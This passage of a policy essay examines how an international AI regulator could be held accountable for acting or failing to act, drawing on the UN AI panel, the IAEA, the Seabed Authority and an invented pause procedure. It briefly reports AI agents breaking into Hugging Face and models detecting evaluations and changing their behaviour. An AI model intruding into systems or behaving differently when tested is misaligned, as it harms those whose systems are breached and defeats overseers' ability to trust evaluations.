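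The UN Security Council is the exception, because it can already issue orders that bind states. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most advanced AI. France argued that these risks fall within the Council's remit. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States has a veto, so the Council is unlikely to act against an American developer.

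### What a body that only reports can get wrong

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

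Suppose a similar agent now caused a long blackout. The Panel knew of the danger, but it had no duty to respond and no power to demand a developer's records or order a pause. It had already warned governments, so most of the blame would pass to them and to the developer. Critics could fault the Panel only for its reporting, for example if it had missed important research or hidden a member's conflict of interest. They could hardly call a brief late, because the Panel decides whether to write one.

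WHO cannot force governments to act either, but critics of its Ebola delay could at least point to its written duty to decide whether an outbreak is an emergency. A similar clause for AI incidents would make the Panel accountable for staying silent without giving it any power over companies. The clause would need a common definition of an AI incident. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called for such a definition at the September meeting of the Security Council.

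*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that outsiders be able to see what a body did, question it before a competent forum, and impose consequences. The Panel does fairly well on the first two, since it publishes its work and its co-chairs answer to the General Assembly up to twice a year. The consequences the Assembly can impose are cruder. It can decline to reappoint members after three years, or end the Panel's mandate at its 2027 review.

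Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings, which protects the science from governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The lack of review also means that a company the Panel wrongly describes as dangerous has no official way to appeal. That is a reasonable tradeoff for independent advice, but it would not be if the body could shut down the company's model.

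### Proposals for a body with powers

Many people want an international AI regulator, and they usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points out that the world has governed global risks before.

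In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. They wanted strong public oversight but proposed no procedure for challenging the authority's decisions.

The IAEA is not an encouraging model of accountability. If its inspectors find that a country has broken its commitments, its 35-country Board of Governors decides what to do and can report the country to the Security Council. Under the agency's model inspection agreement, a country can take most disputes to arbitration, but it cannot challenge the most important decision there, which is the Board's finding that it cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material.

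A neighbouring country that thinks the IAEA's Board is too slow has even less recourse. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The delay may have been wise, since European governments were negotiating with Iran for much of that time, but no independent body had the job of deciding whether it was.

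*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, comes closer to providing for review. It would create an international AI safety commission and a separate tribunal. Such a tribunal could review a refusal to act only if its statute covered omissions and let someone other than the commission's target bring a case, since a developer will readily challenge a pause but has no reason to challenge the commission's failure to impose one.

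In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and track the chips needed for them. The draft deals at length with checking states, but much less with checking the body that would monitor them. Its fixed limits do help, because a body that ignored a run above the limit would plainly have failed, whereas one told to stop "dangerous" models could much more easily excuse not acting.

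Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developers can be verified, reported and independently audited. The same methods would work on a regulator that had to keep records.

### The Seabed Authority and its omissions

The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, already answers to a court that can hear complaints about its inaction. Under Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a member state can bring the Authority's "acts or omissions" before the eleven-judge Seabed Disputes Chamber if it alleges that they broke the Convention or the Authority's rules. Mining companies can sue over their contracts, and applicants sponsored by a state can sue if the Authority refuses them a contract.

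Environmental groups and fishing communities cannot sue in the chamber. This limits its value as a precedent, because the people most exposed to a failure to regulate mining have to persuade a government to bring their case.

Article 189 bars the chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion and from striking down its rules. The chamber can decide whether the Authority exceeded its powers or broke an obligation, and it can award damages. So it could find that the Authority had missed a deadline, but not that it had weighed the risks to marine life badly. The EU's courts came to apply much the same limits under Article 265.

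Up to 2025 the chamber had given only one ruling, a 2011 advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies, and nobody had sued the Authority there. In 2021 Nauru triggered a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules on commercial mining. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline and had still not finished them two years later. A member could probably have challenged this failure in the chamber, but many members welcomed the delay, and even the impatient ones may have expected more from negotiation than from a lawsuit.

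The right to sue a regulator for failing to act is of little use if only states have it and none of them wants to use it. An AI treaty could also give it to accredited evaluators, since they would know what they had reported and when.

### A possible design

The design below and all its figures are invented. In this design, a body of 15 member states can pause an AI model for up to 90 days if nine of them agree.

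1. An accredited evaluator reports a dangerous capability. The body then has 30 days to publish a decision with reasons.
2. Members vote. Each one records its grounds, its estimate of the chance that the danger is real, and the evidence it relied on.
3. The developer preserves a copy of the model and the test records.
4. A year later an independent panel reviews the decision, whatever it was and whether or not anyone came to harm. The treaty names the panel's members before the body opens, so that nobody can neglect to appoint them, as happened with the UN's claims commissions.

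The fixed deadline matters because a body that must answer within 30 days is in breach on day 31 even if no harm results, whereas a body with only a duty to prevent harm would not be. The panel would compare the body's conduct with the body's own written procedure, as the World Bank's Inspection Panel does. It could fault the body for failing to act or for acting wrongly, as Buchanan and Keohane proposed for preventive war.

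Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model can, without human help, disable the control systems of 6 out of 20 simulated water plants. A real attack would cost $10 billion. A 90-day pause would cost the developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $900 million in all, and would have a 40 per cent chance of preventing the attack by giving the developer time to fix the model. If the danger is real, the pause avoids $4 billion in losses on average, so it is worth ordering if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.9 ÷ 4, or about 23 per cent.

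**A needless pause.** Members put the chance at 30 per cent on average and vote ten to five for a pause. On day 40 the developer shows that the simulated plants lacked a safety switch that real plants have. With the switch in place, the model fails in all 20. The body does not meet again, and the pause runs to day 90.

The panel should clear the original decision, since 30 per cent was above the threshold and nobody had yet found the flaw in the test. But if checking the new result would have taken ten days, the last 40 days of the pause were unjustified and cost $400 million. A wrongful intervention can therefore include a wrongful omission, here the failure to lift the pause. Reviewers of the swine flu alarm faced a similar mixture of action and omission.

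**A wrongful refusal.** Suppose seven members vote for a pause and eight vote against, so the model goes on sale. Five of the eight write that the evidence is weak and put the chance at 10 per cent. The other three write that their national institutes found no such capability. Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down water plants in three countries.

The panel opens the evidence that members had to submit when they voted. Two of the three institutes had in fact reproduced the evaluator's result, and the third had never run the test. The panel can fault those three governments for misleading the body without deciding whether the other five were too relaxed. If two of the three had voted for the pause, it would have passed.

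| | Needless pause | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $900 million | $10 billion |
| What the panel faults | Not lifting the pause after day 50 | Three false statements that decided the vote |
| Chance that a correct decision would have avoided the loss | Certain for the last 40 days | 40% |
| Share of the loss due to the error | $400 million | $4 billion |

The last row uses the Dutch courts' lost-chance method from the Srebrenica case. An all-or-nothing rule would have put the refusal's share at zero.

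If no attack had followed, the automatic review would still have exposed the three false statements. Unlike people reviewing a war, people reviewing an AI case can also test the preserved model again. But Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, so a harmless result a year later would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where the design could fail

A full account of why a model is dangerous might teach someone to misuse it, and developers would object to publishing their trade secrets. The regulator could publish short reasons and keep the evidence sealed for the panel. The unavoidable drawback is that the public would have to trust the panel. The Seabed Authority's rules expressly make it liable if its staff leak confidential business information. A similar rule for the AI regulator might persuade developers to hand over more.

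Political capture is harder to prevent. Governments would vote on models made by their own companies or their rivals' companies. Requiring members to give written reasons makes a dishonest vote riskier, though they could still say only that they were unconvinced. Asking each member for a probability helps a little, because after 20 or 30 decisions the panel could see whose estimates were consistently too high or too low.

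The panel could also be captured. The UN's scientific panel has reasonable protections against this, including an open call for candidates, disclosure of interests, and a limit of two members from any one country or employer. The United States still objected to it. According to the Inquirer, an American official criticized the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes avoiding governments altogether and letting a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI. Ordinary citizens would have fewer interests to protect, but they would depend heavily on experts to explain sealed technical evidence.

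The design could make the body too cautious if members feared a $4 billion finding much more than a $400 million one. Some of that fear is appropriate, since the larger finding reflects a larger loss. But members might pause every model that an evaluator reported, and developers might then stop cooperating with evaluators. The panel can limit this risk by judging decisions against the evidence available at the time, as the swine flu reviewers did.

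States might also refuse to join or leave later. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, bypassing the Seabed Authority. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after inspectors had caught it cheating. An AI treaty could require two years' notice, so that no state could leave before a review was finished, and hold a deposit that a departing state would lose, though a powerful country could absorb the loss. Controlling access to advanced chips would be a better incentive to stay, but only for countries that do not make them.

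### Compensation funds

A finding of fault does not by itself compensate the people harmed. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that writers on AI governance have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens after it. Cross-border cases are especially difficult because the developer, the company using the model and the victim may all be in different countries. Tran draws principles from other fields, such as nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. These include strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and funds that pool the risk. Tran sees little prospect of governments agreeing on binding rules, and so does not propose a particular institution.

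Existing compensation funds raise money in two ways. After an oil tanker spill, the shipowner's insurer pays first, and then an international fund pays more, up to a cap, from a levy on companies that receive oil by sea. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a programme for people in 92 poorer countries paid lump sums for serious vaccine injuries, funded by donors at ten cents per dose. The tanker model suits AI better. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private risks in fields that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce a public good, and governments may give little when contributions are voluntary, as happened with the Haitian cholera fund.

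A levy of 1 per cent on AI revenues of $200 billion a year would raise $10 billion in five years, enough to cover one attack like the one on the water plants. Victims would not need to prove that the international body should have ordered a pause. This would help them greatly, but nobody would have to find out why the body had refused, so the independent review would have to continue separately. The fund could then charge more to the three governments that had misled the others. It could repay the developer in the first case by reducing its levy, which would be easier to defend than a cheque.

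The Seabed Disputes Chamber noticed a similar gap in 2011. A mining company might be unable to pay for damage, while the state that sponsored it owed nothing because it had met its obligations. The judges suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider a trust fund for such cases.

No fund of this kind would cover the largest harms people fear from AI. A $10 billion fund would cover only 1% of $1 trillion in damage, and nobody could pay compensation after a catastrophe that destroyed the institutions responsible for paying it. Waiting for proof is also dangerous. The UN panel warned in its preliminary report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, according to the international AI safety report by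 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

For the most severe reports, the treaty could therefore impose an automatic pause if members had not answered by day 30, lasting until they voted to end it. The developer would no longer benefit from members' silence, and members who wanted the model released would have to say so and give their reasons. This would give evaluators a lot of power, so a second, independent evaluator should have to confirm the result before the 30 days begin.
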